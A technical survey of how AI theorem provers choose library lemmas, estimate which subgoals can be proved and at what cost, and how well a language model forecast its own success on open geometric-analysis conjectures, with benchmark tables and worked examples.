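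In 2016 Alexander Alemi and colleagues introduced DeepMath, which applied neural networks to premise selection in Mizar. A year later, in *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*, Loos, Irving and colleagues put similar networks inside the automatic prover E. E assumes that the conjecture is false and derives consequences, called clauses, until it reaches a contradiction. Premise selection happens before the search, but E has to choose which waiting clause to work on at every step. Loos and colleagues trained their network to output 1 for clauses that ended up in a proof and 0 for the rest.

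E could take several hundred ordinary steps in the time the network needed to score one clause, so a search guided only by the network often got through about 1 percent as many clauses. Using the network for the first part of the search and fast hand-written rules for the rest worked better. A few such strategies proved 7.36 percent of the 25,361 Mizar theorems that no automatic prover had proved before, which raised the share of all Mizar theorems with automatic proofs from 56 to 59 percent.

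LeanDojo, which Kaiyu Yang and colleagues released in 2023, brought retrieval to language-model provers for Lean. Its prover, ReProver, looks up results in the library and gives them to a language model, which writes the next step of the proof. Retrieval raised the share of test theorems proved from 47.6 to 51.2 percent. On a harder test, where every proof needed at least one theorem that no training proof had used, the share rose from 23.2 to 26.3 percent.

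### LeanHammer and DAPS

Zhu and colleagues built LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. It first looks for a short proof with built-in rules. If that fails, it tries applying the results chosen by its selector directly and also translates the remaining goals for an external prover. When the external prover succeeds, a Lean program reconstructs the proof from the results that prover used. The selector can recommend lemmas that a user has just written. A typical run takes less than ten seconds.

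The researchers tested it on 500 Mathlib theorems that they had kept out of training.

| Source of the library results | Recall with a list of 32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| ReProver, retrained | 38.7% | 12.0% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| LeanHammer's own selector | 72.7% | 30.1% |
| The human-written proof | 100% | 41.0% |

The ReProver row shows that a bad list can be worse than none. Zhu and colleagues point out that ReProver learned to choose results for the next step of a proof, while a hammer needs results that finish it. MePo has similar recall to ReProver, but the hammer proves more than twice as many theorems with MePo. The theorems it proves with MePo also differ from those it proves with LeanHammer's own selector, and the two selectors together reach 35.9 percent.

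LeanHammer fails on 59 percent of the theorems even when it is given exactly the results that the human author used. Some of these theorems need induction or arithmetic that its search programs don't support, and others aren't translated successfully for the external prover, so better selection can't fix either problem.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPS*, argue that selectors based on similar wording favour popular theorems, which provers have already learned. Their selector also uses Mathlib's dependency network, which has about 6.5 million links between results and the things they rely on, and considers a sample of the results near each candidate. On theorems from files kept out of training, its recall with a list of 16 was 78.7 percent, against 67.3 percent for a retrained version of LeanHammer's selector. Recall was much lower on competition-style problems, at 13.8 percent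 against 2.0 percent.

Chen and colleagues then gave the lists to two language models that write whole proofs, and tested the models on the competition problems in the miniF2F benchmark.

| Share of problems solved | Goedel-Prover-V2, 1 attempt | 4 attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 1 attempt | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 36.5% | 49.9% | 34.1% | 48.2% |
| LeanHammer's selector | 37.5% | 48.9% | 34.9% | 49.2% |
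| DAPS | 40.0% | 54.0% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

The gains are much smaller than the differences in recall suggest. With DeepSeek's prover, the benefit of DAPS drops from 4.0 points to 0.8 as the number of attempts rises from one to four, so extra attempts help nearly as much as a good list. With Goedel-Prover, the benefit grows slightly, from 3.5 to 4.1 points. Neither prover had learned to work from a supplied list, and Chen and colleagues expect larger gains from provers trained to do so.

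### Leakage between training and test proofs

A selector can score well by memorizing near-copies of the test theorems. Mathlib often contains one fact about multiplying on the left and another about multiplying on the right, with almost the same proof. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the selector can succeed just by reproducing its training data. Zhu and colleagues chose their 500 test theorems at random, so such pairs could be split between the two sets. Loos and colleagues kept all the proofs of any one theorem in the same set, which rules out exact repeats but not near-copies.

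Chen and colleagues kept whole files out of training for one of their tests. Surprisingly, LeanHammer's selector had higher recall on theorems from those files than on randomly chosen theorems, at 67.3 against 61.1 percent, although fewer of its 16 suggestions were correct, about 4.5 against 5.7. Theorems in the held-out files evidently use fewer library results, so a list of 16 can cover those results more easily. We therefore can't tell from the two recall figures how much random splitting inflates the scores.

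Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence by testing LeanHammer on six Lean projects outside Mathlib. On average, it proved 14.9 percent of the theorems without selection, 20.7 percent with it, and 26.1 percent with the human author's choices. The selector achieved 79 percent of what the human author's choices did, compared with 73 percent on Mathlib, so near-copies in Mathlib can't explain most of its success. But selection raised the share proved from 6 to 24 percent on a project about Seymour's theorem and didn't change it on two others.

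Language models bring another kind of leakage, because Mathlib is public and the test proofs may be in a model's pretraining data. This would help the model with or without a selector, so the experiment could overstate or understate the benefit of selection.

### Library search by language-model agents

A language-model agent can search the library during a proof and reword its query if the results aren't useful. For example, *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) gives Goedel Prover a tool that takes an informal description of a theorem and returns the names and statements of matching Mathlib theorems. Many agents also use Loogle, a search tool for Mathlib.

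LeanSearch v2 tries to find all the results a proof needs at once. A language model sketches the proof and writes a query for each step, and another model discards irrelevant results. The first model then checks whether the library supports the plan, and can revise it up to three times. Gao and colleagues tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the prover, allowing eight rounds of corrections. On 100 graduate-level algebra problems, the prover solved 4 without search, 14 with a simpler mode that searches only after a failed attempt, and 20 with the full system. The full system makes many extra calls to a language model, so some of its advantage may come from the additional planning.

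Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, added Mathlib's dependency network to this kind of search. Their method uses a random walk that starts at results matching the query, follows links to the results those depend on, and keeps returning to the start. Results that the walk visits often move up in the ranking. On queries that each describe one Mathlib entry, the method put the right entry in the top 100 for 94.7 percent, against 82.7 percent for LeanSearch v2. The real improvement may be smaller, since Gao and colleagues had reported 85.8 percent for their own system on the same queries. When Xu and colleagues tested the method with a prover, they found gains of up to 40 percent over the same prover without search, but at most 10 percent over LeanSearch v2.

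Search also helped on *LeanCat* (2025), a set of category theory problems. An agent built on Gemini 3 Pro solved 17.5 percent of the medium problems with search and 7.5 percent without it, and it solved hard problems only with search.

Other experiments found little or no benefit. In *VERITAS* (2026), removing library search from a system that proved more than 200 theorems changed the total by at most two with either of two language models. *WybeCoder* (2026), which proves that computer programs are correct, gave its agents two search tools. The agents used more computing time but did not prove more.

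In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on theorems from advanced textbooks and lecture notes. On a sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools and 44 without Loogle. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved between 36 and 38 with all its tools and 35 without Loogle. When the researchers instead removed the tools for running Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1.

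Yet both models used Loogle heavily when they had it, with a median of 62 searches per task for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without it, that model's median number of file reads rose from about 7 to 55. The models could therefore manage without a specialised search tool, but the experiment doesn't show that they could manage without looking things up.

It is still unclear whether selection will matter less as models improve. Search made a large difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost none to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two faced different problems with different tools and budgets. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that comparisons between generations of models have to account for such differences. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on olympiad problems that call for informal proofs. It scored 48.7 with library results chosen by DAPS and 46.1 with those chosen by the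 next best selector. They didn't report a score without library results, so the comparison can't show whether selection helped at all. A proper test would give weak and strong models the same problems, with and without access to the library.

Gao and colleagues accept that a strong agent can make up for poor search by rewording its queries or proving the necessary lemmas itself. They argue that good search would still lead to shorter proofs that reuse existing results.

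In advanced mathematics, the needed theorem is often not in the library. Arnal and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that go beyond what Mathlib covers. The strongest model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 281 of the 341 tasks, and its typical solution relied on 20 lemmas that it had written and proved. No selector could have found those lemmas in the library, so the model had to choose which ones to try to prove.

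## Experiments on predicting which lemmas can be proved

A prover that writes its own lemmas needs a way to choose which ones to try to prove. Since about 2021, researchers have trained or prompted models to make that choice. The models mostly estimate how likely the prover is to finish a proof, how long the proof will be, or how much it will cost, rather than whether the lemma is true. So far, using these estimates has saved money more reliably than it has increased the number of proofs found.

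### Goals and decompositions

A prover could show that there are infinitely many primes by following Euclid and proving two lemmas: every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and no prime up to n divides n! + 1. Together they imply that for every n there is a prime larger than n. Or it could keep the first lemma and replace the second with the lemma that no two Fermat numbers (3, 5, 17, 257 and so on) share a prime factor. Each Fermat number then has a prime factor that no other Fermat number has.

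An AND/OR graph records such options. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as an OR node, because any one of its decompositions is enough to prove it, and a decomposition as an AND node, because it needs all its subgoals. Lemmas can be decomposed too, so the graph can be many levels deep. Here both decompositions lead to the same lemma about prime factors, so one proof of it can be used in both. Lean can check that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved the lemmas.

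To choose between decompositions, the prover has to combine each decomposition's subgoal estimates into one value. The table shows three rules for doing this, using invented estimates for a theorem that follows either from lemmas A and B or from lemmas C, D and E.

| Decomposition | Chance of proving each lemma | Product | Steps in each proof | Longest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.45 | 5, 20 | 20 | 25 |
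| C, D and E | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.42 | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 36 |

Multiplying the chances puts A and B slightly ahead. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule. Adding up the steps also favours A and B, and LEVER adds in the same way, usually in dollars. Looking only at the longest proof favours C, D and E.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof scores goals. A goal's value is minus the number of tactics still needed to prove it, where a tactic is a command that solves a goal or replaces it with new ones. When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof counts only the subgoal with the longest proof, which has the lowest value. The researchers call adding the values a natural alternative, since it would minimise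 the total number of tactics. They chose the longest branch because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

That choice ignores the number of parts. Adding thirty more parts of 12 steps each to C, D and E would leave the decomposition's score at −12. The longest branch measures how long the work takes when the prover can work on every subgoal at once, but the total work is the sum of the steps in all the parts.

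Adding also has a flaw, because it counts a lemma twice when two parts of a proof share it. Counting the lemma only once makes it NP-hard to find the proof with the lowest total, so no efficient general method is known. LEVER instead counts a shared lemma in full toward only one of the decompositions that use it.

### Lemmas that fail together

Lample and colleagues multiply the subgoals' probabilities of success because they assume, "for simplicity", that success on one subgoal is independent of success on another. This is the presumption of independence again, and it often fails for lemmas in the same proof.

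Suppose a decomposition has four lemmas, each with a 0.8 chance of being proved, and all four need the same technique. If the prover can use the technique, it proves all four, and otherwise it proves none. The chance of a complete proof is therefore 0.8, but multiplying the four chances gives about 0.41. A rival decomposition has two unrelated lemmas with a 0.7 chance each, so its product is 0.49. Choosing the higher product would favor the decomposition that works 49 percent of the time over the one that works 80 percent. With ten lemmas that all need the same technique, the product would drop to about 0.11 while the true chance stayed at 0.8.

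The estimates also stay the same after the prover proves one of the four lemmas. It is then certain to prove the other three, but the product of their estimates is still 0.8³, or about 0.51.

Multiplying the lemmas' probabilities can also overestimate the chance that a proof succeeds. Suppose a proof needs a number c such that a certain set has at least c elements and any set with c elements contains a certain pattern. A smaller c makes the first lemma more likely to hold and the second less likely. If each lemma has a 0.6 chance and they never both fail, the chance that both hold is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, while the product is 0.36. Gauthier (2021), in *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search*, describes the product as a lower bound on the chance of success, but this is true only if the lemmas tend to succeed together.

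Separate estimates aren't enough to determine which case applies. If four lemmas each have a 0.8 chance of being provable, the chance that all four are provable could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Taking the smallest estimate gives the top of that range, which is right when either all the lemmas are provable or none are. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) uses this rule in a prover for security protocols, and assigns the maximum value of 1 to subgoals that the search hasn't visited.

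### Value functions trained on earlier searches

Gauthier added a value function to TacticToe, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4 that had previously treated every new goal as equally promising. He ran TacticToe for 30 seconds on each of 15,948 library theorems and collected 188,409 goals from the 8,812 searches that succeeded. He used the goals that the search had proved as positive examples and the rest as negative ones, although TacticToe might have proved some of the rest with more time.

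A small neural network learned to separate the two groups with 84.7 percent accuracy on goals kept out of training, but that is only slightly better than answering "no" every time, which would have been right for 82 percent of the collection. With the network's estimates, TacticToe proved 8,913 theorems, 101 more than without them. It proved 239 theorems it had previously missed but failed on 138 it had previously proved.

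The value function in HyperTree Proof Search, called the critic, is a language model restricted to two answers, "provable" and "unprovable". The probability it gives to "provable" is the goal's value. The researchers trained the critic on goals from the system's own searches. The target was 1 for a goal that the search solved and 0 for a goal where every suggested tactic failed. For other goals that the search had visited often enough, the target was the goal's average value at the end of the search, so the critic learned partly from its own earlier estimates.

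If one subgoal in a partial proof is solved and the critic rates the two others at 0.1 and 0.5, the partial proof has a value of 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Lample and colleagues tested the system on unseen theorems from Metamath, another proof assistant. With 32 attempts per theorem, the system proved 61.2 percent of them before it was trained on its own searches and 72.4 percent after. This training also improved the model that suggests tactics, so the gain is not due to the critic alone.

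AlphaProof's network also both suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. It learned from attempts at about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 search steps each. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions couldn't match this even with far more steps. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of extra training on variants of each one.

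Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, come closer to isolating what a value function contributes. They taught two provers to repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages, and compared two ways of choosing what to work on next. One picked at random among all the failed proofs and a fresh start. The other used a value function trained on pairs of options to score later repairs above earlier ones on a path that led to a proof, and a fresh start above any repair that never led to one.

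They tested both on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, with 256 attempts at each of 660 problems. The larger prover solved 104 problems with random choice and 110 with the value function, and the smaller one solved 21 and 25. Before learning to repair proofs, the larger prover had solved 41. Learning to repair proofs therefore helped much more than using the value function to choose what to repair.

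### VERITAS

Training a value function requires data from many searches. VERITAS, released in June 2026, instead prompts a language model to estimate the chance that the prover can complete each partial proof in a few more steps. It first samples five whole proofs of every theorem. If Lean rejects them all, VERITAS keeps the steps before each error as partial proofs and searches for ways to finish them.

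The estimate doesn't decide alone where the search goes. Among the partial proofs that extend the current one, VERITAS looks for the highest value of

V + c√(ln(n + 1)/(1 + m)),

where V is the model's estimate, n is the number of visits to the current partial proof, m is the number of visits to the extension, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Take c = 1 and n = 10. An extension rated 0.6 that has had five visits scores 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23. One rated 0.3 that has had a single visit scores 0.3 + 1.10 = 1.40, so VERITAS tries it next despite its lower rating.

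The same model also estimates the probability that the search will succeed. If the estimate is below 0.1, the theorem gets two rounds of search instead of ten. *VERITAS* compares these estimates with the outcomes on the miniF2F competition problems for two language models. The table combines the results for both language models.

| Estimated chance of success | Theorems | Proved | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
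| Below 0.1 | 52 | 3 | 6% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| 0.6 and above | 31 | 25 | 81% |

The estimates are poorly calibrated in the middle of their range, where VERITAS proved far more theorems than the estimates implied. They are better at ranking theorems, with an AUROC of about 0.86 when estimates in the same band count as ties. But most of this comes from identifying theorems that VERITAS had almost no chance of proving, and without the lowest band, AUROC drops to 0.67. Theorems rated above 0.6 were proved no more often than those rated between 0.3 and 0.6.

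The small budget for low-rated theorems could have made the prediction come true. However, three other methods used their full budgets on the same theorems and did no better, solving at most two of them with either language model.

Removing the estimates altogether had this effect:

| | Theorems proved, of 244 | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with estimates | 212 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 without | 213 | $1.08 |
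| GPT-6 Luna with estimates | 202 | $1.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna without | 207 | $1.72 |

The one extra theorem that Claude Haiku proved without estimates is within the variation between repeated runs. The five extra theorems with GPT-6 Luna cost about 7 cents each, compared with 2.6 cents for each theorem found with estimates. Using the estimates therefore saved money by skipping a few expensive proofs.

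They also had little search to guide, since VERITAS found about 70 percent of its search proofs by the end of the first round and its graphs held only three to five partial proofs on average. A prover that runs for days might benefit more.

### Whether to pay for another attempt

Even a prover that doesn't compare lemmas has to decide when to stop working on one. Suppose each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success on half the lemmas and a 0.1 percent chance on the other half. The first attempt at a randomly chosen lemma succeeds about 15 percent of the time. After ten failures, the lemma is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and the eleventh attempt has less than a 1 percent chance of success.

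Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built a router at ETH Zurich that makes this decision after each failure. It makes another attempt when

q − λc > 0,

where q is the predicted chance that the next attempt succeeds, c is its predicted cost in tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), and λ sets how heavily cost counts. With λ at one millionth and attempts that take 20,000 tokens, the router continues while q is above 0.02. When it stops, the prover abandons the whole decomposition and starts a new one.

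The predicted cost is the average cost of earlier attempts at the same lemma. A logistic regression predicts the probability of success from a weighted sum of three measurements: the number of failures so far, the similarity between the failed proofs, and the share of Lean's error messages that are distinct. The number of failures alone provided just under half of the saving.

The researchers used 85 PutnamBench problems that a larger version of their prover had already solved. They trained the router on 42 and tested it on the other 43. To avoid rerunning the prover for every setting, they generated 64 attempts per problem in advance and simulated searches by drawing on them. Compared with allowing a fixed number of attempts, the router reduced the computation needed to reach the same success rate by 28.2 percent on average. For example, it solved 43.7 percent of the problems with 20.0 million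 units of computation, while the fixed rule solved 44.0 percent with 28.1 million. Across 16 repeats with random divisions of the 85 problems, the average reduction was 24.1 percent.

A router given the true chance of success for every lemma would have saved 71.9 percent. Adding random errors of about 2 percentage points to those chances reduced the saving to 38.6 percent, and errors of 3 points reduced it to 27.7 percent. Small errors matter because the decision is often between chances of 1 and 3 percent, so a forecaster could look well calibrated in bands of width 0.1 and still be useless for this purpose.

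### LEVER

LEVER, introduced in October 2026 by Jain and colleagues at Columbia University, bases its search on predictions of how much effort each goal will take to prove. A language model first writes an informal plan of the proof. LEVER then starts at the theorem and follows the decompositions with the lowest predicted effort until it reaches open goals. For each open goal, the language model writes a Lean proof that may rely on new lemmas, and Lean checks it. LEVER then passes the new effort estimates back up the graph, adding them at each decomposition and taking the lowest option at each goal.

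A goal that already has a decomposition can still receive another, since a language model may come up with a better one when asked again. LEVER therefore keeps an estimate, Ṽ, of what finishing the goal with a fresh decomposition would cost:

log Ṽ = (n log V₀ + log v₁ + ... + log vₖ) / (n + k).

Here V₀ is the initial prediction and v₁ to vₖ are the costs of the k decompositions tried so far. The initial prediction counts as much as n tries, where n = σ²/ρ², σ is the typical spread between tries at the same goal, and ρ is the typical error of the predictions, both measured in logarithms. Averaging logarithms keeps a single try with a very high cost from dominating the estimate.

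Suppose the initial prediction is 10 cents, n is 1, and the first decomposition comes to 40 cents, nearly all of it the predicted cost of its lemmas. The new estimate is

Ṽ = √(10 × 40) = 20 cents.

A fresh decomposition now looks half as expensive as the existing one. LEVER requests one if the ratio of the existing cost to the estimated new cost exceeds a safety margin, because small differences may be noise. If the second decomposition comes to 10 cents, the estimate for another becomes the cube root of 10 × 40 × 10, or about 16 cents. This is more than 10 cents, so LEVER starts on the lemmas of the second decomposition. A failed try yields no decomposition cost to average, so LEVER raises log Ṽ by σ instead.

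A language model makes the initial prediction. It is given the goal and 40 past examples, and it picks one of seven cost bands between 1.6 and 51.2 cents. These predictions accounted for less than 1 percent of total spending.

Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with NearAI's open-source agent, which was then first on the PutnamBench leaderboard. Both used the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 80 problems with a budget of $3 per problem. LEVER solved 96.3 percent of the problems and NearAI's agent solved 80.0 percent. LEVER's average cost was $0.95, 34 percent less than the $1.44 average for NearAI's agent.

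The prices are calculated as if both systems could reuse stored text equally often. With each system's actual costs, NearAI's agent solved 86.3 percent and LEVER's cost advantage fell to 16 percent. The sample may also favour LEVER, since the researchers chose it from problems that had been expensive for NearAI's agent in an earlier run.

Better predictions may have contributed little to the result. NearAI's agent keeps the whole proof in one long conversation and rereads it at every turn, using 42.0 million input tokens per problem. LEVER gives each lemma a separate conversation and used 17.9 million, although it produced more output. Jain and colleagues credit the savings to these shorter conversations. On one problem, LEVER rejected its first decomposition based on the predictions alone and found a cheaper one, but they say such cases are rare. Because the two systems differ in how they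 divide conversations as well as in their use of predictions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions.

### Searching for short proofs and proofs that stay on topic

LEVER can also weigh cost against the quality of the finished proof. It then minimises

remaining cost + λ × (amount of the unwanted property),

where λ is a price in dollars. Jain and colleagues tried two properties on 20 problems, with a budget of $4.50 each. One was length, measured in Lean tokens. The other, which they call topical impurity, is the number of library results a proof uses from outside the subject of its theorem. For example, one can show that half a unit square has area ½ by integrating or by cutting the square in two. The theorem is about areas, so the calculus counts as impure, and the two Lean proofs contain 25 and 6 outside references.

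They compared LEVER with asking NearAI's agent to improve a proof it had already finished. All changes below are relative to the agent's original proofs.

| Aim | LEVER | Cost | Improving a finished proof | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter proofs | 21% shorter | $2.59 | 31% shorter | $1.83 |
| Fewer outside references | 42% fewer | $1.85 | 33% fewer | $2.88 |

The difference makes sense because one can shorten a finished proof line by line, but removing outside references often requires a different argument, and LEVER can choose the argument before completing the proof. Rewriting was also erratic, and in one case raised the number of outside references from 29 to 132. Simply telling NearAI's agent at the start to stay on topic produced proofs with 11 percent more outside references.

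The two aims partly conflict. When LEVER minimised proof length, outside references also fell by 18 percent, but when it minimised outside references, proofs became 10 percent longer. Neither measure is the same as clarity. For example, a proof that consists of a single call to one of Lean's automatic procedures is very short but doesn't explain why the result is true.

### A strong model in a simple loop

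The case against elaborate guidance comes from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which Meta researchers released later in October 2026. A language model edits one Lean file, reads the error messages, can search Mathlib, and submits a proof. If the checker rejects the proof, the model summarises what it has learned and continues from there, repeating this until a proof passes or the money runs out. The system uses no AND/OR graph or value function.

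With GPT-5.5, this loop solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. Comparisons with elaborate systems that use the same language model are more informative.

| Problems | Elaborate system | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved in four attempts, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved in one attempt, $1.08 per problem |
| Five open problems of Paul Erdős, Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% success, $317 per success | 82.5% success, $121 per success |
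| 23 graduate-level theorems, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118 per success | 9 solved, $44 per success |

Goedel-Architect assigns separate agents to the lemmas in a planned proof. AlphaProof Nexus combines language models that rate proof sketches with parallel provers and AlphaProof. It also solved a sixth Erdős problem on which all sixteen of h1's attempts reached Lean's time limit.

Continuing one attempt was often better than starting again. On the same five Erdős problems, a single attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5 percent of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Three separate attempts needed $202 to reach at least that rate, although repeated attempts reached higher rates with larger budgets.

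Moalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should try a strong model in an efficient loop before designing a workflow. Their evidence supports this for finding proofs, but it is weaker against value functions than against prescribed plans, because none of the comparisons adds or removes only a value function. The loop also needs careful design. On 100 Putnam problems, using Gemini 3 Flash with a $20 limit per problem, h1 solved 69 and AxProverBase, another simple loop, solved 18.

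These experiments also weaken the case for LEVER. When the model in h1 summarised its work every ten turns, it solved 72 of the 100 Putnam problems, but with up to 200 turns between summaries, it solved only 60. NearAI's single long conversation may therefore be a poor version of the simple loop. LEVER and h1 both used DeepSeek V4 Flash on PutnamBench, but LEVER's 80 problems leave out the easiest and the hardest, so its 96.3 percent is not comparable with h1's 89.0 percent on the whole set. A fair test would run both on the same problems, along with a version of LEVER that gives every open goal the same predicted cost.

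Predictions could still help a simple loop decide how to allocate its budget. The instructions in h1 tell the model not to give up just because a problem is open, and one successful attempt took 95 hours. When the researchers ran h1 on 236 problems listed as open, it settled eight. Identifying those eight in advance would have saved nearly all the effort.

### Trying to refute a lemma

A decomposition with a false lemma is useless, so a prover should try to find the false lemma early. Suppose a decomposition needs two lemmas, with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of being proved, and an attempt at either costs $1. Starting with the likelier lemma costs $1.90 on average, because the prover usually has to try the other too. Starting with the doubtful lemma costs $1.50, because half the time its failure ends the work. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover for Olympiad problems that follows this logic.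 Its search picks the most promising action and then works on the hardest of the resulting subgoals.

Failing to prove a lemma doesn't show that it is false, though, and a prover can waste its whole budget on a false one. The remedy is to try to prove the lemma's negation too. This can be the better first move even when the lemma is probably true. Suppose a lemma has a 0.7 chance of being true. An attempted proof works 30 percent of the time if it is true, and a search for a counterexample works 90 percent of the time if it is false. The proof attempt then has a 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 chance of settling the lemma, and the search for a counterexample has a 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 chance. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the lemma is true rises to

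0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.96,

and the prover can attempt a proof with more confidence.

The idea of tracking both outcomes comes from game-playing programs. *On AO\*, Proof Number Search and Minimax Search* (2021) describes a 1994 method that keeps two numbers for every position: the fewest unexplored positions that could establish a win, and the fewest that could establish a loss. In the example with lemmas A to E, proving two lemmas (A and B) is enough to prove the theorem, and refuting two (one from each decomposition) is enough to rule out both decompositions. Unlike a game position, which has a fixed list of moves, a theorem can always have another decomposition, so refuting a lemma removes one route to a proof but leaves the theorem open. Refuting the theorem itself requires a proof of its negation.

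Aristotle adds the negation of each goal to its search and divides its effort between proving the goal and disproving it. AlphaProof learned to do both in training, where a scheduler randomly assigned it to prove or disprove each statement. This made badly translated problems useful, since AlphaProof could practice disproving the false ones. Some problems at the 2024 Olympiad asked contestants to find an answer and then prove it. A language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, leaving few for a full proof attempt.

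LEVER's approach needs less computation but risks discarding good decompositions. Its language model can report that a goal is false with only an informal reason, and LEVER then drops that decomposition. Jain and colleagues left out formal refutations for simplicity, because these can turn into long searches themselves. Mistaken reports also occurred in VERITAS, where the two language models marked a total of 21 theorems as false as stated, and VERITAS went on to prove one of them.

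With h1, the checker can accept a formal refutation instead of a proof. Several of the refutations h1 found were very short and concerned famous statements, including the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. The Lean version of the conjecture was missing a hypothesis, and h1 correctly refuted the statement as written. Moalla and colleagues reported these errors, and the maintainers of the collection have since corrected most of them.

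## Tests of language models' odds on open conjectures

The most direct test of a language model's forecasts on open conjectures is the 100-conjecture study, in which Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of success and then had it attempt every problem. Such forecasts are harder to check than a prover's judgment of a lemma, where a mistake usually shows up within hours, because an attempt at an open conjecture can take weeks and there is no known answer to compare it with.

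### One hundred conjectures in geometric analysis

Geometric analysis uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The researchers chose this field because some of them work in it and could judge the solutions. On 12 August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures that it rated as having at least an even chance of being resolved in one or two focused sessions, and gave each a probability between 0.50 and 0.99. Half were little known and half were moderately well known. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 until 1 September, with web access and software for calculations. A solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it, and the researchers later had every solution formalised in Lean.

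A solution could be short. One conjecture concerned the surface area of convex bodies, weighted so that parts far from the centre count for less. It claimed that the weighted area is below 2 in any number of dimensions. For a cube in d dimensions with sides of length 2a, the weighted area is

2d × e^(−a²/4) × erf(a/2)^(d−1),

where erf is the error function from statistics. With d = 9 and a = 2.4 this comes to about 2.01, so the conjecture is false.

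The model found that counterexample while it was still drawing up the list, so the researchers left the problem out of the scoring. They left out 13 problems in all. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its forecasts, two by the model itself and six in published work. The list described five of those six as open. The other five problems were badly posed. The model had answered two of them only by using a gap in the wording, and three were not clear true-or-false statements.

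For the remaining 87 problems, the average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3 percent.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
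| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score (the average squared error) was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. AUROC, which measures only the ranking, was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Most of the squared error comes from overconfidence. The average forecast is 0.513 higher than the success rate, and subtracting that gap from every forecast would lower the Brier score to about 0.087. That is only slightly better than the 0.093 that would result from forecasting the overall success rate, 0.103, every time.

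Khaitan and colleagues found that the high forecasts often relied on a plausible reduction, an argument that replaces the problem with one that looks easier. The problem rated 0.90 reduced to a family of inequalities that the model could not prove. Another, rated 0.85, reduced to whether two explicit quantities had the right signs, which the model also could not determine.

### Attacking only the highest-rated problems

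Seventeen problems had forecasts of 0.75 or more. The model solved four of these (23.5 percent) and five of the other 70 (7.1 percent), so it solved highly rated problems at 3.3 times the rate of the others.

For a laboratory that can afford only 17 attempts, the alternative is to pick 17 problems at random. That would produce

17 × 9/87 ≈ 1.8

solutions on average, so following the forecasts would have more than doubled the yield. Expecting four solutions from random choice would take about 39 attempts. The laboratory would still miss five of the nine problems that the model could solve.

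With so few successes, luck could explain the difference. If the forecasts were worthless, a group of 17 would still contain at least four of the nine solved problems about 7 percent of the time. The nine also amount to only about six separate successes, because one argument solved two problems about magnetic fields on curved spaces and another solved three problems about a single family of surfaces. When the researchers resampled the data in groups of related problems, the 95 percent interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5.

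Eight of the nine solved problems came from the little-known half of the list, so simply ranking every little-known problem above every better-known one does about as well as the forecasts. On the 92 problems that were open at the start, counting the five badly posed ones as failures, the AUROC is 0.716 for this ranking and 0.718 for the forecasts.

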